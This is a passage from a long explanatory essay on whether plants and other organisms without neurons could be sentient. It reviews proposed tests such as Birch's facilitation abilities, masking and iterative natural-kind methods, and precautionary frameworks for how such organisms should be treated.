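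A more serious difficulty is that the Druids can know everything about the aeroplane except what to call it, whereas with a plant there seems to be something further to know. If cutting a vine hurts it, the pain is there whatever English speakers decide to call conscious. Maher says his claim holds even when everyone agrees that they are talking about what it is like to be something. Accepting this probably requires thinking that experience is just a physical or functional property, so that once we know everything a vine does and how it does it, there is no further fact about what it feels. A reader who finds that hard to believe has good reason to think that plants either feel or do not.

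Maher's comparison with measuring instruments is useful here. In direct sunlight, an ordinary thermometer does not give the true air temperature, because it also responds to heat radiating from nearby objects. The thermometer works properly, but it is being used outside the conditions in which people can take its reading at face value. Researchers developed the pain checklist for animals with nervous systems, so a pass by an organism without one may be misleading in the same way. They would have to find out what else can produce a pass before they could say how much it should count.

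## Could a better test be designed for organisms without neurons?

Organisms get credit on the animal checklist for resembling creatures that most people already think are conscious. Hansen (2024), in *A critical review of plant sentience*, thinks arguments from resemblance have stalled the debate about plants. Similarities in behaviour, or between a plant's veins and a nervous system, do not in themselves indicate consciousness, so finding more of them will not settle the question.

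Hansen proposes testing plants with Birch's theory-light approach, but does not try to say whether they are sentient. Nobody has run such a test on a plant, and Hansen concludes that there is no evidence of plant sentience. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a trait can be weak evidence without being part of a good test. But the existing evidence is not the kind that would persuade a sceptic.

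### Three abilities that consciousness seems to help

The theory-light approach assumes only that conscious perception makes certain abilities easier, which Birch calls the facilitation hypothesis. Supporters of most theories of consciousness could accept this, but anyone who thinks experience has no effect on thought would have to reject it.

Birch suggests three abilities, each with some support from experiments on people:

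- **Learning across a gap.** In Robert Clark and Larry Squire's experiments with a tone and a delayed puff of air, people learned to blink at the right moment only if they were aware of how the two were related. Those whom a distracting task kept from noticing could still learn when the two overlapped.
- **Rapid reversal.** In a 2018 experiment, arrowheads appeared before a target. People who saw the arrowheads learned whether the target usually appeared on the side they pointed to, and adapted within 100 trials when the rule changed. When a mask hid the arrowheads, people did not adapt.
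- **Linking different senses.** Watching a speaker's lips can change which syllable people hear. This effect vanished when researchers kept people from consciously seeing the lips.

The evidence is better for the first two abilities than for the third. Two other teams confirmed that people need awareness to learn when there is a gap between the stimuli, but one of them did not replicate the finding that awareness makes no difference when the stimuli overlap. Some psychologists think that all human associative learning requires awareness. On the third ability, a later study reported that people linked sounds and images without being conscious of either. Birch suspects that some of them consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a word, and considers the question open.

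A critic can always say that an animal uses one of these abilities unconsciously. Birch therefore looks for a cluster of abilities that appear and disappear together, which would be stronger evidence than any single ability. Researchers would present the same stimuli in a way that should stop the animal from perceiving them consciously, as masking does in people. If the three abilities vanished together while simpler learning survived, the abilities would probably depend on consciousness, and the mask would probably have worked, even though the animal could not report what it had perceived.

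No insect had completed this test when Birch proposed it. Honeybees can link a smell with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, but studies have not shown that they learn the length of the gap, as Clark and Squire's volunteers did. Bumblebees can time intervals of 6, 12 or 36 seconds between rewards, and after learning a pattern of scents they prefer a matching visual pattern. Bees also adjust quickly when a learned rule is reversed. But researchers had not checked whether masking removes all these abilities at once.

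### What a plant would have to do

Mallatt and colleagues dismiss conditioning in plants as evidence of consciousness because people can be conditioned unconsciously. The theory-light approach avoids this objection by looking for kinds of learning that people apparently cannot do unconsciously. A plant would still need to show simple learning as a baseline, and no laboratory has independently reproduced the reported conditioning in peas.

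That first step is feasible now. In the 2016 experiments, 28 of 44 daytime seedlings followed the fan's cue. If the true rate were 64%, as in that sample, a researcher would need about 140 usable seedlings for a 90% chance of distinguishing it from random growth at the usual 5% threshold. Markel had to exclude about 40% of his seedlings, so the researcher would need to plant about 230. Testing learning with and without a gap, each with a strong and a masked cue, would take four groups of that size, or more than 900 seedlings.

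Adding a gap is also simple in principle, because the fan can stop before the light comes on. But nobody knows how long the gap should be for a plant. If the breeze sets off a chemical change that lasts an hour, a ten-minute gap does not separate the two events. Birch raises a similar worry about bees, since a smell may linger until the sugar arrives. The plant would also have to respond at the right time, and a pea's growth into one arm of a maze does not show when it expects the light.

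Peas are even less suited to testing reversal, because each seedling chooses an arm only once. The original training gave each seedling nine sessions in three days, so 100 sessions would take more than a month, and the plant would outgrow the maze long before then. *Mimosa* would be more suitable because it can fold its leaves repeatedly, although researchers would have to prevent habituation from hiding the result.

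The single-celled *Stentor* may be a better place to start than any plant. It responds to a tap immediately and recovers, so researchers could run many trials on many cells. They could adapt the 2026 preprint's experiment by leaving a gap between the weak and strong taps, then reversing which signal predicts the strong one. To test the third ability, they could use light as the signal, since *Stentor coeruleus* avoids bright light. All of this depends on other laboratories confirming that *Stentor* learns by association.

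A test of whether peas can link senses would take the least extra work, because the original design already pairs moving air with light. We would also learn the least from it, because researchers do not know which links between senses people learn with the help of consciousness.

### Hiding a stimulus from a plant

Masking is the hardest step. A researcher could try making the breeze weaker or shorter, but a weak cue might cause trouble simply because it is weak. The possible results would mean different things:

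| What happens as the cue gets weaker | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All learning stops at the same point | The plant no longer detects the cue |
| The abilities fail one after another | Some tasks are harder than others |
| The three abilities fail together, but learning with overlapping cues continues | The cluster that Birch predicts |
| Nothing changes | The procedure is not a mask, or the abilities do not depend on consciousness |

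Only the third result would favour consciousness, so the prediction could easily fail. This makes the test more informative than checking whether plants respond to damage, which they were almost certain to do. All three tasks might still rely on one unconscious mechanism, such as a short-lived chemical record of the cue. To test this, researchers would have to examine the mechanism and check whether the three abilities also occur together across many species.

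Ether can't replace a mask, even if it seems easier to use, because a mask has to leave a plant's simple abilities intact and ether stops seeds from germinating and flytraps from closing. *Plant cognition after Darwin* nonetheless compares the experiments on anaesthetised plants with tests of sentience in fish. A dose of anaesthetic that removed only the three demanding abilities would be more interesting, and researchers could look for one once they had a plant that reliably learned.

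### Conscious and unconscious processing in one organism

Ivanchei and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to show that plants are sentient should first find a way to separate conscious from unconscious processing in a plant. Their theoretical reason is that the main theories of consciousness describe both kinds of processing.

Comparing responses to seen and unseen stimuli already works in humans and has begun to work in animals. In a 2021 experiment, a brief visual cue signalled that a target would appear somewhere else, and rhesus macaques had to find the target. Cues that lasted long enough to see made the monkeys faster, while subliminal cues made them slower. Presumably a monkey that saw the cue could use the rule, whereas an unseen cue drew its attention to the wrong place. Opposite effects are better evidence than a weaker effect, because merely weakening a cue should not reverse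 its effect.

Researchers could adapt this design for seedlings by always following a flash of blue light on the left with a long period of light on the right. If a strong flash made trained seedlings grow right and a faint one made them grow left, the two flashes would have opposite effects, as in the monkeys.

Opposite responses do not by themselves show learning, because some single-celled algae swim towards dim light and away from bright light without any training. The researchers would need a control group of seedlings that received the same flashes and light, but at unrelated times. If the trained seedlings had learned, only they would reverse direction.

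Ivanchei and colleagues suggest a simpler comparison for plants, between stimuli with only local effects and stimuli that make a larger part of the plant move in a coordinated way. Researchers can already make this comparison with *Mimosa*, since a light touch folds a few leaflets and a harder one folds many more. But the size of a response is a poor guide to consciousness. Shivering involves most of the human body but doesn't require awareness, and a person can consciously move just one finger.

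Even a clean result would show only that a plant has two kinds of processing, not that either is conscious. The human immune system also has two kinds of response, one fast and general and one that learns. In people, we know which process is conscious because they tell us. A plant could meet the requirement in principle, but it would also need the rest of Birch's cluster to suggest that the difference was related to experience.

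### Checking a test without knowing the answer

Negro and Mudrik describe three ways to decide whether a test of consciousness works. Researchers could compare its results with intuition and reject a test that classifies spoons as conscious and dogs as unconscious. This is reasonable for clear cases, but it doesn't help researchers decide what to conclude if a houseplant passes, which is Dung's dilemma again. They could instead derive the test from a theory, but no theory has general support. Negro and Mudrik prefer a third method, the iterative natural kind approach, which Bayne and colleagues also recommend.

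A natural kind is a category that exists in nature whether or not people have named it. Gold is the standard example. Every sample has atomic number 79, and for that reason gold samples share a cluster of other properties, such as being yellowish and malleable. If consciousness is a natural kind, its signs should also cluster, and researchers could find the cluster before they knew what explained it. They would work in steps:

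1. Run several tests on people who can report their experiences, both awake and under anaesthetic, and see which results go together.
2. Run the same tests on a less certain group, such as unresponsive patients.
3. Give more weight to tests that agree with one another and less to those that do not, and revise the earlier conclusions if necessary.
4. Move on to another group and repeat.

In The Transmitter, Bayne applies the same idea to theories. Researchers would use their best theories to judge where a marker is reliable, then use the markers to improve the theories, without treating either as fixed. His example is the "global effect", the brain's reaction to a break in a repeated pattern of tones. For example, if people repeatedly hear three identical tones followed by a different one, their brains react when they then hear four identical tones. This reaction seems to require consciousness,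 unlike the reaction to a single odd tone. Researchers have found the global effect in newborns, which may be evidence that newborns are conscious. But Bayne accepts that a sign of consciousness in adults may mean something else in infants, and he thinks we would learn little or nothing from finding the effect in an AI system.

One encouraging example from medicine is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Integrated information theory inspired PCI, but Negro and Mudrik say it is now supported more by its success in predicting which patients will recover consciousness. A researcher can therefore accept the test while rejecting the theory. Recovery provides a later check on the test, as birth does for a pregnancy test. An oak can't provide this check because it will never be able to report whether it felt anything.

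### From people to an oak

Each step outward needs at least one test that works on both the old group and the new one. The best-supported tests do not reach trees:

| Test | How a person or animal passes | Obstacle in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| PCI | The brain's response to a pulse is as complex as in awake or dreaming people | Nobody can say what score a conscious tree would have |
| Global effect | The brain reacts when a pattern of tones changes | A tree has no brain response to compare |
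| Opting out | Bees decline difficult choices after researchers punish their mistakes | Nobody has shown that plants learn from the results of their choices |
| Learning across a gap | People and perhaps bees learn that one event follows another after a delay | Researchers first need a plant that reliably learns |

Learning is therefore the most promising basis for a better test, but its link with consciousness is disputed even in people. Negro and Mudrik add that a very different organism might be able to do unconsciously what humans can do only consciously.

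Uncertainty also grows as a test is applied to organisms less like healthy adults. Suppose a researcher moves from healthy adults to patients, infants, other mammals, insects and finally plants, and is 80% confident at each of the five steps that the test still tracks consciousness. Her confidence that it works in plants is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4 when the test works and is no evidence when it doesn't, the overall likelihood ratio is about 1.3. A pass would then raise a prior of 10% only to 13%.

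Iteration could improve those odds if the tests kept agreeing at every step, but researchers disagree about where to start. Bayne and colleagues suggest human cases such as patients, infants and fetuses. Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, reply that it is unclear what makes one case "closer" to a healthy adult than another. They want to include many animal species from the start, because researchers can run a wide range of tests on them and see which results cluster. This seems the better route for studying plants, since experiments on nematodes and jellyfish could show which tests still work without a brain before researchers try them on organisms without neurons. Bayne and colleagues' chart of groups to test includes AI systems and xenobots (small living machines built from cells), but not plants.

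To justify each step, Negro and Mudrik propose a method they call analogical abduction. Scientists came to understand sound as a wave partly by comparing it with water waves, because the two behaved alike in ways that a wave would explain. Similarly, an oak would need a set of features that relate to one another the way the features that explain or result from consciousness do in humans. Sharing a chemical such as glutamate would not be enough. Negro and Mudrik admit that nobody has settled how close the match must be.

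They also warn that we usually learn less from a failure than from a pass. A test that relies on following instructions will miss someone who is dreaming, and tests may also miss faint forms of consciousness. Timing matters too, since the peas in the original study appeared to learn only during their daytime, and an oak might fail a test in January that it could pass in June.

### What Branding's decision tree says about trees

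Branding drew up a decision tree for judging whether an organism's lack of the usual markers counts against consciousness. The user starts with a method of choosing markers and answers up to two questions about it. The tree ends in either "symmetry", meaning that an organism without enough markers is probably not conscious, or "asymmetry", meaning that researchers cannot tell.

| How researchers choose markers | Questions | Branding's answers |
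|---|---|---|
| From a theory | Could different kinds of body produce consciousness in different ways? If so, can a theory cover them all? | Possibly; probably not |
| By analogy with humans | Do the first markers favour organisms like us? If so, can any feature rule out consciousness? | Probably; not without assuming a theory |
| From what consciousness does | Does it do the same job in every species? If not, does it always occur where information is available for general reasoning? | Not established; unclear |

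On the routes based on theories and analogies, answering "no" to the first question or "yes" to the second leads to symmetry. On the route based on what consciousness does, answering "yes" to either question leads to symmetry. Branding's own answers lead to asymmetry on all three routes.

The first route depends on the "Distribution Catch-22". Researchers need a general theory to know which organisms are conscious, but they can't build one without already knowing that. The third route challenges the theory-light approach, because the abilities Birch uses come from studies of humans. Branding compares consciousness to keratin, which forms claws and scales in reptiles but also hooves and fur in other animals, so someone who studied only reptiles would not discover everything keratin does.

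An oak lacks almost all the proposed markers, so symmetry implies that it is probably not conscious. Asymmetry leaves the question open, as do Branding's own answers. The Debrief's *Do Trees Think?* nevertheless reports that his model places trees "firmly outside the boundaries of awareness". The article's reasons are that trees lack a nervous system, do not behave like animals and respond only automatically. These may be good reasons to doubt that trees are conscious, but they do not address the questions on which the decision tree depends. On the first route, for instance, the lack of a nervous system counts against an oak only if consciousness cannot arise in another way or a general theory shows that consciousness requires a nervous system.

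Branding's paper mentions trees only in an opening quotation from the Tibetan philosopher Gendun Chopel, and never assesses them. Chopel describes people arguing that trees are sentient because they fold their leaves at night, and traditional Buddhists answering that leather also shrinks near a fire. He then asks whether these Buddhists would dare give the same answer about a Venus flytrap. In Michigan State University's *Streamlining the consciousness debate, from trees to hermit crabs*, Branding says there is now serious debate about plant consciousness, but does not take a position.

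A missing marker always counts slightly against consciousness, so the choice between symmetry and asymmetry is better seen as a choice about how much it counts. The iterative approach could make it count for more. If researchers tested enough kinds of animals to build a theory that covered several ways of being conscious, they could get around the Catch-22, and an oak's missing markers would be stronger evidence that it feels nothing.

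## How should such organisms be treated while the question is open?

Nobody has yet run these better tests on a plant, and people still farm shrimp, spray insects and cut down oaks. How to treat an organism depends on how likely it is to be sentient, how badly it might suffer, and what people would have to give up to prevent that suffering.

### From a score to a decision

The simplest method is to multiply the probability that an organism can suffer by the amount of suffering at stake. Suppose a farmer has a million wheat plants and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that wheat can suffer. The field then counts as 1,000 suffering plants. If each would suffer as much as a pig, the field outweighs a shed of 500 pigs. At 1 in a million, the field would count as a single suffering plant. Nobody can justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other, so the method gives no stable answer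 for plants.

Another method is to act only when the evidence for an organism reaches a set threshold. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) describe the eight-criterion checklist as such a standard for judging when precautions to protect invertebrates may be justified. A threshold stops tiny probabilities from dominating the decision, but someone has to choose where to set it.

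Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, sets two thresholds, and he does not reach them simply by counting criteria. The higher one is for sentience candidates. Their sentience must be a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and there must be enough evidence to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An organism that falls short of this is an investigation priority if it meets two conditions:

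- Further research could plausibly lead people to recognise it as a sentience candidate.
- Human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

If an animal is a sentience candidate, people whose decisions could make it suffer have a duty to consider which precautions are proportionate. The term does not imply that the animal probably feels or that it has rights. Birch would have panels of citizens judge proportionality by asking whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. He expects that they would not ban driving or pesticides, though both kill insects. In a June 2026 reply to critics, *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, he also calls robust rights for individual insects untenable. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Birch's book and two others, finds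 that all three books contain principles that look radical at face value, and that all three play this down.

### Where Birch places each group

| Category | Organisms | What Birch proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience candidates | Adult vertebrates; octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; crabs, lobsters and their close relatives; adult insects | Debate and adopt proportionate precautions |
| Investigation priorities | Penaeid shrimps and their close relatives, insect larvae, spiders, snails and other gastropods, nematodes | Research, and licences for companies that farm them |
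| Neither | Plants and single-celled organisms | No precautions based on their possible sentience |

The nematode shows how much judgement goes into turning a score into a category. A generous scorer can say it meets five criteria, but Birch is sceptical of all of them except nociceptors. He thinks, for example, that hunger affects the worm's response to danger too directly to count as weighing one against the other. A hermit crab that accepts a stronger shock to keep a better shell seems to do more, because it must somehow represent how good the shell is.

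Insect larvae show why a precaution needs good evidence. A larva's brain develops as it grows, so an older larva is more likely to be sentient than a younger one. A farmer might therefore decide to slaughter larvae early. But young larvae are small, so the farm would have to kill many more of them to produce the same amount of protein, and total suffering might rise. Birch thinks companies that want to farm such animals should have to pay for the missing research and follow a welfare code written by independent experts.

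### Why plants and single cells are in neither group

Humans affect plants on an enormous scale, so plants easily meet the condition about human activity. Birch excludes them because of the state of the evidence.

Birch identifies five positions on what sentience requires that he thinks policymakers must take seriously. The most restrictive ties sentience to brain mechanisms found only in primates. The most inclusive ties it to the midbrain, a region deep in the vertebrate brain, or to anything that does a similar job, such as the central complex in insects. All five require a brain, so none of them allows for sentience in a plant or a bacterium. Views outside this range might be true, but he thinks they are too speculative to guide serious decisions.

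His example is brain death, after which the heart can keep beating for a time and the spinal cord may still work. If courts gave weight to the idea that any living tissue can feel, they would have to ask whether removing a donor's organs might hurt. They do not ask this, and transplants save many lives as a result. The argument is strong because hardly anyone who defends plant sentience wants to stop transplants. A defender could still reply that a whole plant regulates and repairs itself in ways that a donated kidney does not.

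Birch also contrasts plants with octopuses, which have passed pain tests designed for mammals. In one experiment, octopuses scraped with their beaks at the site of a painful stimulus, learned to avoid the chamber where they had felt its effects, and came to prefer a chamber where they had felt the effects of a local anaesthetic. Birch challenges plant scientists to produce comparable results, and says such results would shake many people's confidence.

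The challenge is fair, but meeting it might not be enough. A plant that passed every behavioural test would still have no brain, so it would fall outside all five positions. Birch allows that new evidence could widen the range but does not say how much would be needed. The same question arises for *Stentor* if other laboratories confirm that it learns by association. Box jellyfish are on neither of his lists of animals, although their ability to learn to avoid collisions seems a good reason for further research.

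### Does the framework take sides?

Birch wants people to be able to agree on precautions without first agreeing about what consciousness is. He therefore places many views in a "zone of reasonable disagreement", including biopsychism, which he calls reasonable but highly speculative.

In *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), a commentary in *Animal Sentience*, the philosopher Farhan Lakhany argues that this combination does not work. A plant must provide evidence to count as a candidate, but biopsychists consider that kind of evidence irrelevant because they think being alive is enough. Birch could relax the evidence requirement to stay neutral, but then every living thing would become a candidate and the framework would no longer guide anyone. If he keeps the requirement, the framework gives guidance but makes the kind of theoretical commitment it was meant to avoid.

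Birch does not appear to have answered this objection. At the start of December 2026, the journal's page for his *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) listed 21 commentaries and no response from him. His replies to earlier critics, in *Sentience and the science-policy nexus* (2025), concern language models, fetuses and the relationship between science and policy.

As a partial answer, Birch writes in the book that biopsychists can accept his five positions as the ones with enough evidence to guide policy now, while hoping that later evidence will support their own view. This may satisfy someone who holds biopsychism as a hunch, but it will not satisfy Reber and colleagues, who think they already have a compelling case.

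Lakhany is right that the framework is not neutral. Any policy has to treat some things as evidence and ignore others, and Birch's choice rules out biopsychism in practice. But relaxing the requirement would not make every living thing a candidate, because Birch also asks for enough evidence to identify risks and design precautions. Accepting biopsychism would not be enough to work out what a bacterium finds unpleasant or how to protect it. If Birch treated biopsychism as a realistic possibility, plants would be more plausible investigation priorities.

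Adenitire (2026), in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, worries that Birch's framework will protect animals too little, because its search for agreement will settle on the minimum that people with very different moral views can accept. Such a process would protect plants even less, because most people start out thinking they owe plants nothing.

### Moral status by degrees

Birch's categories have sharp edges, so an organism either qualifies for precautions or does not. Terrill and Veit (2024), in *Better to be a Pig Dissatisfied than a Plant Satisfied*, propose a sliding scale instead. They use "sentience" for any experience at all, and their argument has three assumptions:

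1. Sentience comes in degrees, as complex traits that evolve usually do.
2. Plants may have a faint form of it, which they call quasi-sentience.
3. Moral status, meaning how much a being matters for its own sake, also comes in degrees and depends on how sentient the being is.

Terrill and Veit argue that plants may matter a little for their own sake, though less than animals. Given a choice between saving something quasi-sentient and something that feels nothing, a person should save the quasi-sentient thing. When the interests of plants and animals conflict, the animals should usually win, even when there are many plants and few animals, though an entire forest might outweigh one pig. Terrill and Veit recommend treating plants this way because they might be sentient, without claiming that they are.

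This position lets people take plants seriously without treating a lettuce like a pig. But it confuses a small chance of feeling with a faint feeling. The evidence in the debate bears mainly on whether plants feel at all, and does not show that any feelings they have are weak. Terrill and Veit recommend giving plants a very low value until there is more evidence, partly because this preserves the priority of animals. Their proposal therefore already includes that priority, and the sliding scale does not independently support it.

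Harnad rejects the first assumption. In *Plant Sentience and the Precautionary Principle*, he argues that intelligence comes in degrees but sentience does not, because an organism either feels something or feels nothing. Feelings can still vary in strength and duration, so on his view a plant could matter less because its feelings were weaker.

### Mattering without feeling

Some people think a plant can matter even if it feels nothing. According to the University of Vienna's *The Ethics of Human-Plant Interaction*, the Swiss constitution has protected the dignity of creatures, including plants, since 1992. Switzerland's Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology (ECNH) was responsible for working out what this means in practice, and published its conclusions in 2008 as *The dignity of living beings with regard to plants*.

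The members first compared their intuitions, but these differed so much that they could agree only that people should not harm plants arbitrarily. They then worked through a series of questions, including whether plants are sentient. Slightly less than half doubted it. A small group thought it probable, and a group of the same size thought current knowledge was not enough to answer the question. An even smaller group thought nobody could ever answer it.

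Although they disagreed about sentience, a clear majority held that living things count morally because they are alive. Most also thought that someone can harm an organism that has no conscious experience, for instance by destroying its ability to grow or reproduce. On this view, a plant could fail every indicator of consciousness and still count morally. But the same reasoning covers bacteria, so people who accept it need another way to decide which organisms deserve attention.

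The ECNH gives the example of a farmer who, after mowing grass for his animals, cuts the heads off wild flowers for no reason on his way home. All the members thought this wrong. Most thought the farmer wronged the flowers, while a minority objected only to the attitude his behaviour showed.

Most members accepted genetically modifying plants, provided the plants could still reproduce and adapt. Most thought that using a plant requires less justification than using a vertebrate. They also thought that people may do what they must to plants to survive, as long as it is appropriate and they take precautions.

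### Two ways to be wrong

The first possible mistake is to neglect a being that feels. Birch tells the story of Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 had inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and did not respond to anyone for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube. Once she could communicate through a keyboard, she described how frightening it had been, especially when they used suction through her mouth. If plants feel, people are making a similar mistake when they mow lawns or clear forests.

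The opposite mistake is to use limited resources to protect something that feels nothing. Suppose a government can pay for one new welfare code, for either shrimp farms or tomato greenhouses. Birch cites figures of 200 to 500 billion shrimps farmed each year, and some breeders cut off the animals' eyestalks, which a code could ban. Nobody knows what a tomato code should ban, because nobody knows whether pruning, picking or drought would be worst for the plant, or whether ether would relieve it or only stop it from responding.

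If we assume, for illustration, a 20% chance that shrimps can suffer and a 0.5% chance that tomatoes can, money spent on shrimps is 40 times as likely to help a being that can suffer. Spending it on the greenhouses would be better only if the code would prevent more than 40 times as much suffering, assuming that tomatoes do suffer. Nobody could design a code with much chance of doing that without knowing what hurts a tomato.

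Harnad thinks that precautions for plants would waste money and weaken efforts to protect animals. People slaughter huge numbers of animals that almost certainly feel, mostly for taste and out of habit, and campaigners rely on evidence of sentience to persuade them to stop. He argues that if plants were called sentient too, the word would lose its force and people would have another excuse to keep killing animals. Terrill and Veit report that Ginsburg and Jablonka similarly worry about how the public would understand the term.

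Harnad offers no evidence for this prediction about how people would react. Concern for plants might equally make some people more careful about animals. Terrill and Veit reply that giving moral status to a plant takes none away from a pig. That is true, but public attention and inspectors' time are limited.

Studying these organisms takes fewer resources than protecting them. A large experiment on learning in peas would divert few resources from protecting animals while reducing the risk of wrongly neglecting plants.

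### What this means for diet

Farmed animals eat plants, so the possibility that plants can suffer is a poor reason to keep eating meat, though people sometimes offer it as one. A pig eats several kilograms of feed for every kilogram of meat it yields, so eating pork usually kills more plants than eating crops directly, as well as killing the pig.

Terrill and Veit agree with the philosopher Josh Milburn that a vegan diet is still the best choice, other things being equal. Harnad adds that humans can live without meat, but cannot give up plants as well until someone invents a fully synthetic diet. Animals that graze on wild pasture are a partial exception because they eat plants that people cannot digest, and grass usually survives grazing.

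Someone who wanted to spare plants as well as animals could choose foods that do not require killing the plant. Picking an apple leaves the tree alive, and wheat has usually died by harvest time, but a carrot is still alive when someone pulls it up. Jain ascetics in India go much further, because their tradition includes plants in the cycle of rebirth. According to Birch, they may accept donated food but may not cook or have anyone cook for them.
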